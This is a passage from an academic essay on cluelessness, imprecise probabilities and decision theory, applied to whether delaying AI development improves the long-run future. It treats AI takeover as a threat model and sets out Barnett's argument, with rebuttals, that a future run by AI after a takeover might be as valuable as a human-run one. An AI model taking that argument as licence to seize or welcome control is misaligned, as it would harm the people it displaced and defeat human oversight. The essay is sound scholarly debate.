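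In their illustrative simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and jumping ten years ahead raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. That is an enormous gain on Bostrom's scale, but its size depends on parameters they chose partly to make the curve easy to see.

Critics have doubted that wealth would have this effect. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, the 2020 model assumes that consumption drives existential risk, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets this criticism, but it doesn't fully answer a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, who points out that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and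 Aschenbrenner assume a single planner who makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, and they admit that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

The model also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Danger grows with technology as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and multiply the danger by (1 + t)^(−2). With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster technological progress raises k to 1.5, cumulative risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

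This is the "asymmetric acceleration" that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns about. Slowing AI gives safety research and institutions longer to work if they improve mostly with time, but holds them back if they improve mostly by using more advanced AI.

Some dangers come from developing a technology and would not persist if progress stopped. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these transition risks, and call the dangers of living at a given level of technology state risks. Let the hazard from development grow with the speed of progress raised to the power z. Going faster also shortens each step, so the risk per step varies as speed^(z − 1). The effect of doubling the speed, with safety policy unchanged, is:

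| z | Risk of each step after speed doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | twice as high |

At z = 1, developing a technology carries a risk, like a round of Russian roulette, that doesn't depend on how quickly the next one follows. Developing technologies faster therefore doesn't change the total risk, though not developing them would. If policy responds well to danger, acceleration can lower risk even at some values of z above 1. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay about the paper, this rate can be finite when faster growth increases transition risk.

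Losing control of AI looks mostly like a transition risk, since the danger comes from building the first systems that could take over. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics look more like state risks. Delaying AI could reduce the risk of losing control while prolonging exposure to the other two. The growth models don't show which effect is larger. Their main result is an argument against slowing technology as a whole, which is different from delaying AI while vaccines and disease monitoring keep improving.

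### Whether an AI-run future would be worse

Even if delay were certain to make an AI takeover less likely, that would be a reason to delay only if a takeover would be bad for the long-run future. Bostrom's argument applies most easily to a catastrophe such as an asteroid strike that would kill everyone and leave no successor. But AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves.

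Barnett argues that the usual case for delay misses this difference. Utilitarians count the welfare of all beings, whatever their species. If AI systems could flourish, their replacing us would not destroy most future value, and treating it as such a loss would favour the human species for its own sake. He compares this replacement to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. He still thinks it would be terrible for the people it killed, but those same people could gain greatly from earlier medical progress, a point he developed in an essay of January 2026.

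This is a dispute about u, the value of an AI-run future relative to a human-run one, in the formula for the net effect of delay, r × (1 − u) × 100 − c. Suppose, as before, that delay cuts the chance of takeover by two percentage points and that c, the loss from delay itself, is 0.5. If u is 1, lowering the risk has no value, so delay does net harm of 0.5. If u is 1.2, because AI systems would create more welfare than people would, delay does net harm of 0.9. If u is −0.5, because the AI-run future contains more suffering than happiness, delay has a net benefit of 2.5.

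One reason Barnett's opponents give for thinking u is low is that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them could contain no welfare at all. Barnett answers that many people who argue for delay also accept theories on which a mind depends on the computation being done, whatever hardware does it. On those theories, AI systems could well be conscious. But the ability to plan and pursue goals may not be enough for experiences that matter, so u could still have a wide range of values.

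Other critics argue that the next generation will care about many of the same things as this one, because parents and children share genes and a culture, whereas AI systems might care about something quite different. Barnett replies that developers train AI systems on human writing, and that the phrase "human values" hides large disagreements between people. He also asks why a utilitarian should assume that humans would aim at everyone's welfare more reliably than AI systems would.

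Preferring human values because they are *ours* is coherent, but it isn't impartial in the sense that cluelessness arguments use. A better impartial reply is that people already care somewhat about each other's suffering, while it is uncertain what an AI that seized control would care about. Barnett can fairly answer that this is a prediction and needs evidence. He accepts that the risk of unconscious AI or immense suffering could support a utilitarian case for delay, but he objects that the usual case for delay doesn't make that argument.

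I find it hard to see how anyone could be confident that u is close to 1, but I find it nearly as hard to rule that possibility out.

### Whether the effects last

These arguments assume that a change in AI's timing makes a lasting difference. Most historical events seem to matter less as time passes, and the "washing-out" objection is that the effects of today's AI policies will fade in the same way. If so, near-term effects could still determine which timing is better.

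Christian Tarsney develops this objection in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023). His model includes later events that cancel the difference an action made. If you save civilisation this century and an asteroid destroys it in the next, the long-run future is the same as if you had failed. If the chance of such an event each year is w, a difference lasts 1/w years on average, or about a century when w is 1%.

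In the earlier example, delay cuts the chance of takeover by two percentage points, and an AI-run future is worth 20% as much as a human-run one. Delay therefore gains 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 years' worth of value for each year the difference lasts. The difference has to last 5 ÷ 0.016 years, or a little over 310, to make up for five lost years. If w is above about 0.3%, the five lost years outweigh the gain from delay.

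Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so the distant future contains far more value than the near future. Making w ten times smaller then multiplies the expected gain by about 10,000, compared with 10 if civilisation stays the same size. He concludes that the expected value of influencing the far future looks robustly high, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

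The main reply to the washing-out argument is that AI could lock some effects in. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI helps to survive for an extremely long time. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but a regime could use software, which can be copied exactly, to enforce the same rules indefinitely. No historical example exists on this scale, so the argument depends on what the technology might make possible.

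Even a small chance of lock-in is enough to answer the objection. A 1% chance that the difference lasts a million years gives it an expected duration of at least 10,000 years, far more than the 310 needed. Given these numbers, someone would have to be almost certain that the long-run effects fade in order to dismiss them.

Lock-in doesn't show whether delay is good, though, because it could preserve a benevolent government as well as a cruel one, and a delay might put either in charge at the critical time. Barnett adds that people must apply the same standard to both sides. Someone who says the benefits of safety research will last for billions of years can't simply assume that the social effects of earlier AI will fade.

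### Greaves's conditions

AI's timing meets the first two of Greaves's conditions fairly clearly. Delay could systematically improve the long-run future by giving safety research time to catch up, but it could also systematically worsen it by prolonging exposure to other catastrophes or letting less careful developers take the lead. These arguments draw on different evidence, so they don't cancel out as the two stories about the old lady and the dictator do. The main argument that the conditions don't hold is that the effects fade over time, which would leave neither side with a *substantial* long-run advantage.

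The third condition, that it is unclear how to weigh the reasons, is more controversial. Many people in the 2023 debate thought they could weigh them. Those who expected AI systems to be safe by default mostly opposed a pause, and those who expected the opposite were more willing to support one. One participant concluded that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and only slightly about values. If that is right, better evidence could resolve much of it. Researchers can study whether safety work is catching up with capabilities, and governments can find out how well they can monitor large collections of chips.

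Evidence of that kind would do less to settle whether AI systems would have lives worth living, or which values would still be in force in a million years. It also wouldn't cover considerations nobody has thought of yet. An official could therefore become much better at predicting the risk of takeover and still not know how good or bad a takeover would be.

The condition is also easier to meet for some policies than others. "Delay" covers both a six-month pause by a company with a secure lead and a global ban with no end date. An official might reasonably judge that the arguments favour the first while having no idea about the second. This leaves open whether she must turn that judgment into a precise probability.

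## 2019 to 2025: sets of probabilities and the dispute over best guesses

An official may feel that the arguments favour a short pause but still refuse to say how likely the pause is to help. Philosophers can describe this state of mind formally, but they disagree about whether it can be rational.

### A set in place of a number

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Your credence in drawing a red ball should be one third. For black, the evidence allows anything from zero to two thirds. The principle of indifference treats black and yellow as equally likely, which gives black one third. Someone who distrusts that principle can use imprecise probabilities, a set of probability assignments that the evidence permits. One assignment in the set gives black a probability of 0.1, and another gives it 0.5. Every assignment gives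 red one third and "black or yellow" two thirds, so the set is imprecise only about how that two thirds divides between black and yellow.

Each member of the set yields its own expected value for every option, so a person who has to choose needs a further rule. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, works with the maximality rule. Let R be the set, and let EV_P(a) be the expected value of option a under the assignment P. Then:

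- a is better than b if and only if EV_P(a) > EV_P(b) for every P in R.
- a and b are equally good if and only if EV_P(a) = EV_P(b) for every P in R.
- a is permissible if and only if no available b has EV_P(b) > EV_P(a) for every P in R.

If some members of R favour a and others favour b, the two options are incomparable. A small bonus for one option will usually still leave some members favouring each, which is the pattern that the small-improvement test detects.

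### Two charities

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the malaria charity could do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The money for one wish could therefore do as much good there as saving about two to ten young children's lives.

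Peter Singer and others conclude that a donor who wants to do the most good should choose the bednets. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow:

1. Under any reasonable probability assignment, long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational donor will have a set of probability assignments.
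3. The set is wide enough that at least one member gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. By the maximality rule, the donor should prefer the bednets only if every member favours them.
5. So an impartial donor need not prefer the bednets. She need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

The first premise depends on how much is at stake. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom in which cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Bednets presumably affect extinction risk at least slightly, through population, the environment or the pace of invention. On the second premise, Mogensen adds to Greaves's case by pointing out that studies disagree about whether births fall enough to offset the number of children saved.

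The third premise is the weakest, and Mogensen admits he can't prove it. He appeals to intuition, because philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a set of probabilities the evidence justifies. One proposal was that your credences should cover every objective chance that your evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin with a black side and a grey side, drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards grey has a partner equally biased towards black. The coin could have any bias, but your credence that it will land grey should be exactly one half. So complete ignorance about an objective chance doesn't always justify an imprecise credence.

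Mogensen concludes that some widely shared commitments conflict. He knows of no compelling decision theory that counts the whole long-run future, respects the depth of our uncertainty and still supports the usual rankings of charities. He argues that nobody can rule out the maximality rule, not that it is correct, and he is still inclined to believe the usual rankings. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that Mogensen still understates the uncertainty because he leaves out matters about which people know even less.

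Mogensen also doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future, such as warning people about AI, would do better under the rule, since nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims. Max Daniel accepted his verdict on the two charities but did not share this broader doubt. Commenting on Pablo's forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), he said he thought that avoiding human extinction has positive expected value, though not obviously so, and in 2023 he said that he still believed this.

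### Three estimates of delay

In the invented example, the official has three estimates of the net effect of delaying AI: +1.1, −0.3 and −1.3. Suppose each comes from one member of her set. Not delaying has a net effect of zero. Because one estimate is positive and two are negative, neither policy is better than the other, and both are permissible. The cheaper method of delay adds 0.1 to each estimate, which changes none of the signs, so both policies are still permissible.

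Averaging doesn't settle whether to delay, because the result depends on the weights. Equal weights gave about −0.17, which counts against delay, but weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give +0.34, which supports it. Neither set of weights seems unreasonable, and if she can't say which is better supported, her best guess is as arbitrary as those of the two donors who estimated 51% and 49%.

But she may know something about the weights. If she weights the other two estimates equally, delay breaks even, as before, when Estimate 1 has a weight of 8/19, or about 0.42. If she is sure that this weight should lie between 0.5 and 0.7, every weight in her range favours delay, so delay ranks higher under the maximality rule even though she has no exact probability. The policies are incomparable only if her range includes weights on both sides of 0.42. Someone who claims to be clueless about AI's timing therefore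 has to justify the width of the range, and the lack of an exact number is not enough to do that.

The rule can also exclude an option that is permissible in a two-way comparison. Once the cheaper delay is available, it beats the original delay by 0.1 on all three estimates, so the original is no longer permissible. The official still can't rank either version against not delaying, but she can avoid the wasteful one.

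Some people want a rule that gives more answers, such as choosing the option whose worst expected value across the whole set is highest. This rule matches the way many people bet on the urn. They prefer betting on red to betting on black, but they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single credence fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely. The worst-case rule requires both preferences because it favours bets with known odds, whereas the maximality rule only permits them.

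The worst-case rule has an odd result for AI policy. It compares the policies' total values, so its result depends on p, the chance of takeover without delay. The value of p did not matter when the official compared the policies one estimate at a time. Suppose first that all three estimates put p at 10%. Then suppose instead that Estimate 1 comes from a pessimist who puts p at 50%.

| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 | Worst case |
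|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, p = 10% throughout | 92 | 99 | 92 | 92 |
| Delay, p = 10% throughout | 93.1 | 98.7 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| No delay, p = 50% in Estimate 1 | 60 | 99 | 92 | 60 |
| Delay, p = 50% in Estimate 1 | 61.1 | 98.7 | 90.7 | 61.1 |

She shouldn't delay in the first case but should in the second. The recommendation changes, even though nobody has changed their mind about what delay would achieve, because it depends only on the most pessimistic estimate. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it, and that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid free information.

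### Having to choose anyway

A common, impatient response is that the official will either delay or not, so she might as well admit that she leans one way. In the discussion under Pablo's post, a commenter called Halstead argued that credences should always be sharp. He also pointed out that you could argue in a similar way that you are clueless about your own interests, and said that he still wouldn't walk blindly into the road outside his hotel.

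An official may have to choose a policy even if she can't rank the options. Buridan's ass should pick one of two equally good meals, and a person can likewise pick between options that are incomparable. Her choice also doesn't show what the evidence supports. If she picks delay under pressure, she may have had no more reason for it than for the alternative.

Daniel's answer about the road is that your own future is much easier to reason about than the world's. Your life is short, most remote effects on you plausibly cancel out, and you can correct many mistakes, for instance by quitting a job you come to hate.

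Incomparability does have the drawback raised in the objection. Someone who accepts it can't use impartial value to decide what to do, so she needs some other basis for her decision.

### Guesses that would change with more thought

Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that there is a deeper problem here, but he doesn't think imprecise probabilities describe it well. He would give a precise best guess on each hard question and say how easily it might change. Your credence that economic growth in poor countries improves the distant future is fragile, because a week's thought might change it a lot, whereas even a year's thought wouldn't change your resilient credence that a fair coin will land heads.

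This gives him another way to separate simple from complex cluelessness. Nobody will ever learn which movements of the hand prevent hurricanes, so there is no point in studying the question. The effect of population growth on the long-run future is difficult to study but probably not hopeless, and learning about it matters far more than slightly improving the estimate of how many deaths a bednet prevents. He thinks it is a mistake to spend so much effort on the bednet estimate and so little on population growth. If he were forced to give the money away, he would still choose the bednets over Make-A-Wish rather than toss a coin.

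Lewis objects to the maximality rule mainly because a single member of the set can prevent a comparison. If delay comes out better under 99 members but not under the other, the rule gives no ranking, even when that one member seems less plausible than the rest. People also have trouble telling what their own sets contain. In the AI example, an official who drops Estimate 1 should reject delay, so her conclusion may depend on whether she counts one estimate as reasonable. Precise credences face a similar problem, as the averages of −0.17 and +0.34 show, but Lewis thinks it is much less serious because adding one outlying estimate with a small weight barely changes an average.

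Lewis also worries that if a set of priors is wide enough, evidence will never narrow the resulting credences. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and admit every possible prior. However many times you toss it, your credences in heads will still span every value between 0 and 1, because some priors are so resistant to evidence that the tosses barely change them. A defender of wide sets can exclude such priors. If she admits only those that carry as much weight as ten imaginary tosses, then after 600 heads in 1,000 real tosses her credences will all lie between 0.594 and 0.604. Lewis considers such exclusions ad hoc. He also points out that the evidence about, say, whether a larger population raises extinction risk will be much weaker than a thousand tosses, so even mildly resistant priors would barely change. Someone who thinks the far future is mostly unknowable may regard that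 as the right result.

Lewis's most interesting evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and did no research, but he answered 10%. No country scheduled one, so his Brier score was 0.02. This score measures squared error, so a perfect forecast scores zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Across all his questions Lewis averaged about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32, both much better than chance. Someone who had refused to name a number might have turned down good bets.

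The obvious difference is that forecasters can look at how often similar events have happened. Lewis replies that they regularly go beyond such records. Early in 2019, a forecaster who wanted to know whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could start from the usual rate of staff turnover. But no statistic could determine how far she should adjust that estimate when the press reported that his job was at risk, so she had to use her judgment.

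This counts against using imprecise probabilities whenever a question is complicated, but it is much weaker evidence about the far future. Forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right and can learn which of their instincts to trust, while nobody has ever been scored on predicting effects a thousand years away. The track record also concerns events. It may therefore justify some confidence in an estimate of r, the amount by which delay cuts the chance of takeover, but it doesn't support any estimate of u, the relative worth of a future run by AI, because no forecasting question about that will ever resolve.

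Trammell had suggested that people's guesses on a hard question may do no better than chance during an initial period of thought, which could last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the forecasting results as evidence that this period is usually short. It is hard to see how he could find out whether it is also short for questions of value whose answers nobody can check.

Fragility and indeterminacy are also compatible. To call a best guess fragile, you must already have one. An official who can't choose between −0.17 and +0.34 may have just as little idea what she would conclude after another year's thought. Lewis shows why she should spend that year thinking if she can, but not that she would be irrational to end it without a precise number. He says that if these questions turned out to be hopeless, he would treat them with rough indifference, like the hurricanes,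 but giving up on weighing the reasons for and against delay doesn't make them symmetrical.

### Money pumps

Other arguments are meant to show that people with incomplete preferences will harm themselves by their own standards. Mogensen discusses one from Adam Elga (2010), which uses two bets on the same proposition. The first pays $15 if the proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

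Suppose your credences in the proposition run from 0.1 to 0.8. At 0.8 the first bet has an expected value of −$5, and at 0.1 the second has an expected value of −$7.50. The maximality rule therefore permits you to decline each bet when it is offered, so you can miss a guaranteed gain without ever breaking the rule.

A money pump goes further and leaves you worse off than you were at the start. Johan Gustafsson uses such arguments in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend completeness, the requirement that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. The official's policies can supply an example:

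1. She has a plan for the cheaper delay, worth +1.2, −0.2 or −1.2.
2. Someone offers to replace it with no delay. Neither is better, so she may accept.
3. Someone then offers to replace no delay with the costlier delay, worth +1.1, −0.3 or −1.3. Again neither is better, so she may accept.

She now has the costlier delay, which leaves her worse off by 0.1 on every estimate than if she had kept the cheaper one. An official who used one fixed set of weights would never make both swaps.

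She might protect herself by refusing any swap that is worse on at least one estimate. But if she starts with the costlier delay, she can get stuck with it, because she will refuse to swap it for no delay even if a second swap would then get her the cheaper delay. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that incomplete preferences do imply a strategy that is worse than some available alternative. One of its writers had previously disagreed, seeing nothing inherently wrong with an imagined agent that keeps whichever pizza it has and never trades.

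A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* replies that this applies only to agents who judge each trade separately and refuse whatever is worse by any of their standards. Other rules avoid the loss while leaving the preferences incomplete. The official can compare whole plans before she starts. Keeping the cheaper delay is better on every estimate than ending up with the costlier one, so the maximality rule excludes the plan that ends with the costlier delay. The same method handles Elga's bets, since taking both is better than declining both under every probability function in the set. The official can also avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse.

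Critics object that these remedies let the past determine what is rational now. Two officials could face the same choice between no delay and the costlier delay, and one would have to refuse the delay only because she once held a cheaper version. If rational choice depends only on the options still available, these remedies are mistaken, and the money pump is a serious argument that incomparability is irrational. But it isn't clear why a rational person should ignore her earlier choices when doing so leads her into a certain loss.

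Without that assumption, the money-pump argument shows only that people with incomplete preferences need memory and planning that others can do without. This may be a bigger problem for governments than for individuals, because a new administration often has little interest in the plans its predecessor gave up.

### A bonus on a sealed envelope

Caspar Hare raised a different problem in 2010. Suppose a clerk puts an order to delay AI in one envelope and an order not to delay it in another, tossing a coin to decide which goes in which. He then attaches a small bonus, worth 0.1, to the left envelope. The official must sign one envelope without opening it.

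The case for the left envelope is that both envelopes offer the same even chance of each policy, and the left one also has the bonus. But if delay is on the left, she is comparing delay plus 0.1 with no delay. If delay is on the right, she is comparing no delay plus 0.1 with delay. Neither option is better in either case, so however the coin landed, what's in the left envelope isn't better than what's in the right one.

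According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Hare cautiously sided with the first argument. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also sides with it, because it holds that people should follow stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. Roughly, this principle says that one gamble is better than another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Francis and Gustafsson also defend stochastic dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, against the rival principle that you needn't disprefer a gamble if it is certain not to give you an outcome you disprefer.

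The maximality rule gives the same answer as Hare. Every member of the official's set assigns the coin an even chance, so the left envelope is better by exactly 0.1 under all of them. But an adviser who shared her beliefs and values and had looked inside the envelopes would have no preference between them, whatever he had seen. She knows this and should still prefer the left one, so she has to reject the attractive principle that you should defer to someone who has your values and knows more than you do.

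Someone with precise credences doesn't face this conflict. Her adviser would normally have a preference, and the preferences he might have would average out to the value of the bonus. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops the difficulty into a proof that no decision theory for people with such mixed preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints together. Accepting incomparability therefore means giving up at least one of those constraints, but this doesn't show that incomparability is irrational. A defender can say that deferring to the adviser is sensible when he would know which option is better, but that in this case there is no fact about which is better.

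### An impossibility theorem

The most ambitious argument is meant to show that incomparable options don't exist. Lederman gives a simple version of the conflict behind it in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Outcomes are scored on two scales, and one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Then neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is better than (0, 0). But a fair coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has an average score of (1, 1), which is better than (0, 0) on both scales. If gambles should be judged by their averages, this one is better than (0, 0), even though neither of its possible outcomes is.

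Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, derive a similar conflict from weaker assumptions about what is good for people. In their framework an outcome specifies who exists and what life each of them has, and a lottery gives probabilities to outcomes. A life is *personally* better if it is better for the person who has it, and an outcome is *impersonally* better if it is better overall. There are five premises:

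1. **Richness.** For any finite group of possible people, and any assignment of lives to them other than nonexistence, there is an outcome in which exactly those people exist and have those lives. For any finite set of outcomes and any probabilities over them, there is a lottery with those probabilities.
2. **Negative Dominance.** If no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of another, the first lottery is not better than the second.
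3. **Personal Good.** Suppose each possible person is equally likely to exist under two lotteries. If the first gives everyone at least as high a chance as the second of a life at least as good as l, for every life l, then the first lottery is at least as good. If it also gives someone a higher chance for some l, it is better.
4. **Incomparability Transmission.** If two lives are personally incomparable, then two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person has are impersonally incomparable.
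5. **Small Improvements.** If an outcome is incomparable with each of two others, then it is possible either to make it better for one person or to make it worse for one person, while leaving it equally good for everyone else and still incomparable with both.

Together these imply that no two lives are personally incomparable. For the proof, suppose that a and b are incomparable lives, perhaps an artist's and a banker's, and let a+ be a slightly better version of a. A fair coin decides what happens to two people:

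| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | a | b | a+ | b |
| Second person | b | a | a | b |

Incomparability Transmission implies that an outcome in which both people get a, or both get b, is incomparable with one in which they get different lives. Small Improvements implies that this remains true if one person gets a+ in the outcome where both would have got a. (The proof is much the same if only a slight worsening preserves incomparability.) So neither outcome of Lottery 2 is at least as good as either outcome of Lottery 1, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. But the second person has the same chances in both lotteries, while the first has an even chance of a+ or b in Lottery 2, instead of a or b. Personal Good therefore implies that Lottery 2 is better. The premises contradict each other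 unless all lives are comparable.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from single lives to whole populations, and the population version matters more for AI. The same contradiction would follow if swapping one pattern of lives for another always made outcomes incomparable, no matter who else existed. They conclude that it is hard to believe in incomparable outcomes without giving up either Negative Dominance or Personal Good.

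They also think that people who believe in incomparability should give up Negative Dominance, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a and b are incomparable in the sense that two complete rankings are both acceptable. On one, a is worth 10 and b is worth 0, and on the other these values are reversed. Let a+ be worth one more than a on both. Lottery 1 is worth 10 on both rankings. Lottery 2 averages 10.5 on both, because its two outcomes are worth 21 and 0 on the first ranking and 1 and 20 on the second. Lottery 2 is therefore better on both rankings, even though each of its outcomes is better than any outcome of Lottery 1 on one ranking and worse on the other.

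The maximality rule works in the same way, so anyone who uses it already has a reason to doubt Negative Dominance. Rejecting Negative Dominance, as with the sealed envelopes, means giving up the idea that you should defer to a better-informed adviser. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and rejects Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better. People who use the maximality rule with expected values can't do this, because those expected values satisfy Independence.

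Tarsney and colleagues also show that the two main premises, Negative Dominance and Personal Good, can conflict even when all outcomes are comparable, provided there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population size. In their example, the possible people come in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each possible outcome, everyone in the last group to exist has a bad life, worth −1, and everyone in the earlier groups has a good one, worth +1. The last group always outnumbers the rest by one, so the total is always −1. But Tarsney and colleagues choose the probabilities so that each person, if she exists, has a two-thirds chance of a good life. Reversing all the signs gives a lottery that offers everyone worse prospects but is certain to produce a better total. At least one of the premises therefore has exceptions, and a defender of incomparability can ask why there shouldn't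 be more.

If all the premises are true, incomparable lives are impossible, which is a stronger conclusion than any of the other arguments supports. But the theorem concerns the value of fully specified outcomes, in lotteries with known probabilities. It may imply that each particular AI-run future has a definite value compared with each human-run one, so that there is always a fact about u for the official to discover. She would still not know which of those futures to expect, and the theorem does not settle whether she must have a single probability for each. Someone could accept every premise and still be unable to rank delay against no delay, because the evidence supports a range of probabilities and the ranking depends on which of them is used.

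## 2021 to 2025: the argument from unforeseen possibilities

So far the official has had to decide how to weight three estimates of what delay would do, each of which gave a definite value to a future run by AI and to one run by people. A real official has no such list of estimates, because some of the outcomes that matter have never occurred to her, and most of the others she can describe only in terms that cover a huge range of futures.

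Decision theorists call it unawareness when a person has never conceived of an outcome, or has conceived of it only in coarse outline. "AI takes over" is a coarse outcome because it covers both futures in which nothing has any experiences and futures full of thriving minds.

Ordinary uncertainty is easier to handle. Suppose a health minister can close schools during an outbreak. Closing them saves ten lives if the outbreak spreads and leads to four deaths if it doesn't, and she puts the chance of spreading at 40%. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 lives. She doesn't know whether the outbreak will spread, but she knows what closing schools would do in either case. Now suppose that instead of saving ten lives, closing schools has some benefit of a kind nobody has examined, and that there is a third possibility no one in the ministry has thought of. She can't calculate the expected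 gain until someone fills in the missing values, and the answer may depend on who does.

### From Roussos to DiGiovanni

The usual fix is to add a "catch-all", an extra outcome that stands for everything the decision-maker hasn't thought of. She gives it a probability and a value, like any other outcome, and calculates as before.

Joe Roussos, a philosopher in Stockholm, questioned whether this works for longtermism, the view that people who want to do the most good should focus on the very long-run future. He gave his talk, "Unawareness for Longtermists", at the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, held online in June 2021. Unawareness is a small problem for a charity evaluator who wants good short-term results for one population, but a much bigger one for someone who counts every consequence, because the effects she is unaware of may well be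 the largest. The catch-all doesn't help her much, since nobody has explained how she should value it.

In a joint project with Karim Jebari, Roussos also looked at side effects. If a project targets a catastrophe with a tiny probability, the risks it creates by accident can easily exceed the risk it removes. (This is less of a worry for AI takeover, to which many people assign a probability that is anything but tiny.)

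DiGiovanni developed the problem in a four-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). His 2026 summary restates the argument in three premises.

### The three premises

Slightly condensed, DiGiovanni's argument runs:

1. **Normative premise.** To justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
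2. **Conceptual premise.** If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting this idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. A and B are then incomparable.
3. **Empirical premise.** Largely because of unawareness, your understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. When a reader asked whether he thought everyone is clueless all the time, DiGiovanni answered that at present we are probably clueless about which of any two actions is better.

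The normative premise doesn't require you to know what answer your idealised self, who has the same evidence as you but far greater powers of reasoning, would give. For example, if for every x you had exactly as much reason to think she would say +x as −x, you should expect zero. But the premise does rule out stopping at "this sort of thing usually works". A rule of thumb gives you an impartial reason only if you can say why it should track total consequences.

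Some critics think certain actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive that one action is impartially better than another, because this depends on the balance of an enormous number of consequences. A strong feeling about that balance is only as reliable as the understanding of the consequences behind it. That seems right about total consequences, though the narrower claim that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed is still obvious.

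DiGiovanni expects the most useful criticism to target the normative premise, or the part of the conceptual premise that rejects "best guesses", and he says he is relatively confused about both. Where the argument goes wrong also matters in practice. Someone who rejects the normative premise and leaves out the effects she can't judge will probably end up working on near-term causes. Someone who accepts it but trusts her best guesses has to look for the action that seems best after she weighs every consideration she can find, however strange or unwelcome.

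### Expected value with gaps in it

When outcomes have no precise values, expected value in the usual sense isn't defined. DiGiovanni replaces it with unawareness-inclusive expected value, which is a set of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the gaps. He builds it in four steps:

1. List the outcomes you are aware of, each of which describes many possible worlds, and add a catch-all for the rest.
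2. Break each outcome into more specific scenarios.
3. Give each scenario a value, and collect the probability assignments over scenarios that you have no good grounds for choosing between.
4. Work out the expected value under each assignment.

If v(w) is the value of scenario w, and R is the set of probability assignments, then the unawareness-inclusive expected value of a strategy s is the set

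{ Σ P(w | s) × v(w), for every P in R }

where the sum runs over all the scenarios.

Suppose an AI takeover could happen in only two ways, one worth 0 and the other worth 10. The expected value of a takeover is 2 if their respective probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and 8 if those probabilities are reversed. Agreement about the chance of takeover wouldn't narrow this range, because the disagreement is about which kind of takeover it would be. DiGiovanni compares strategies using an analogue of the maximality rule.

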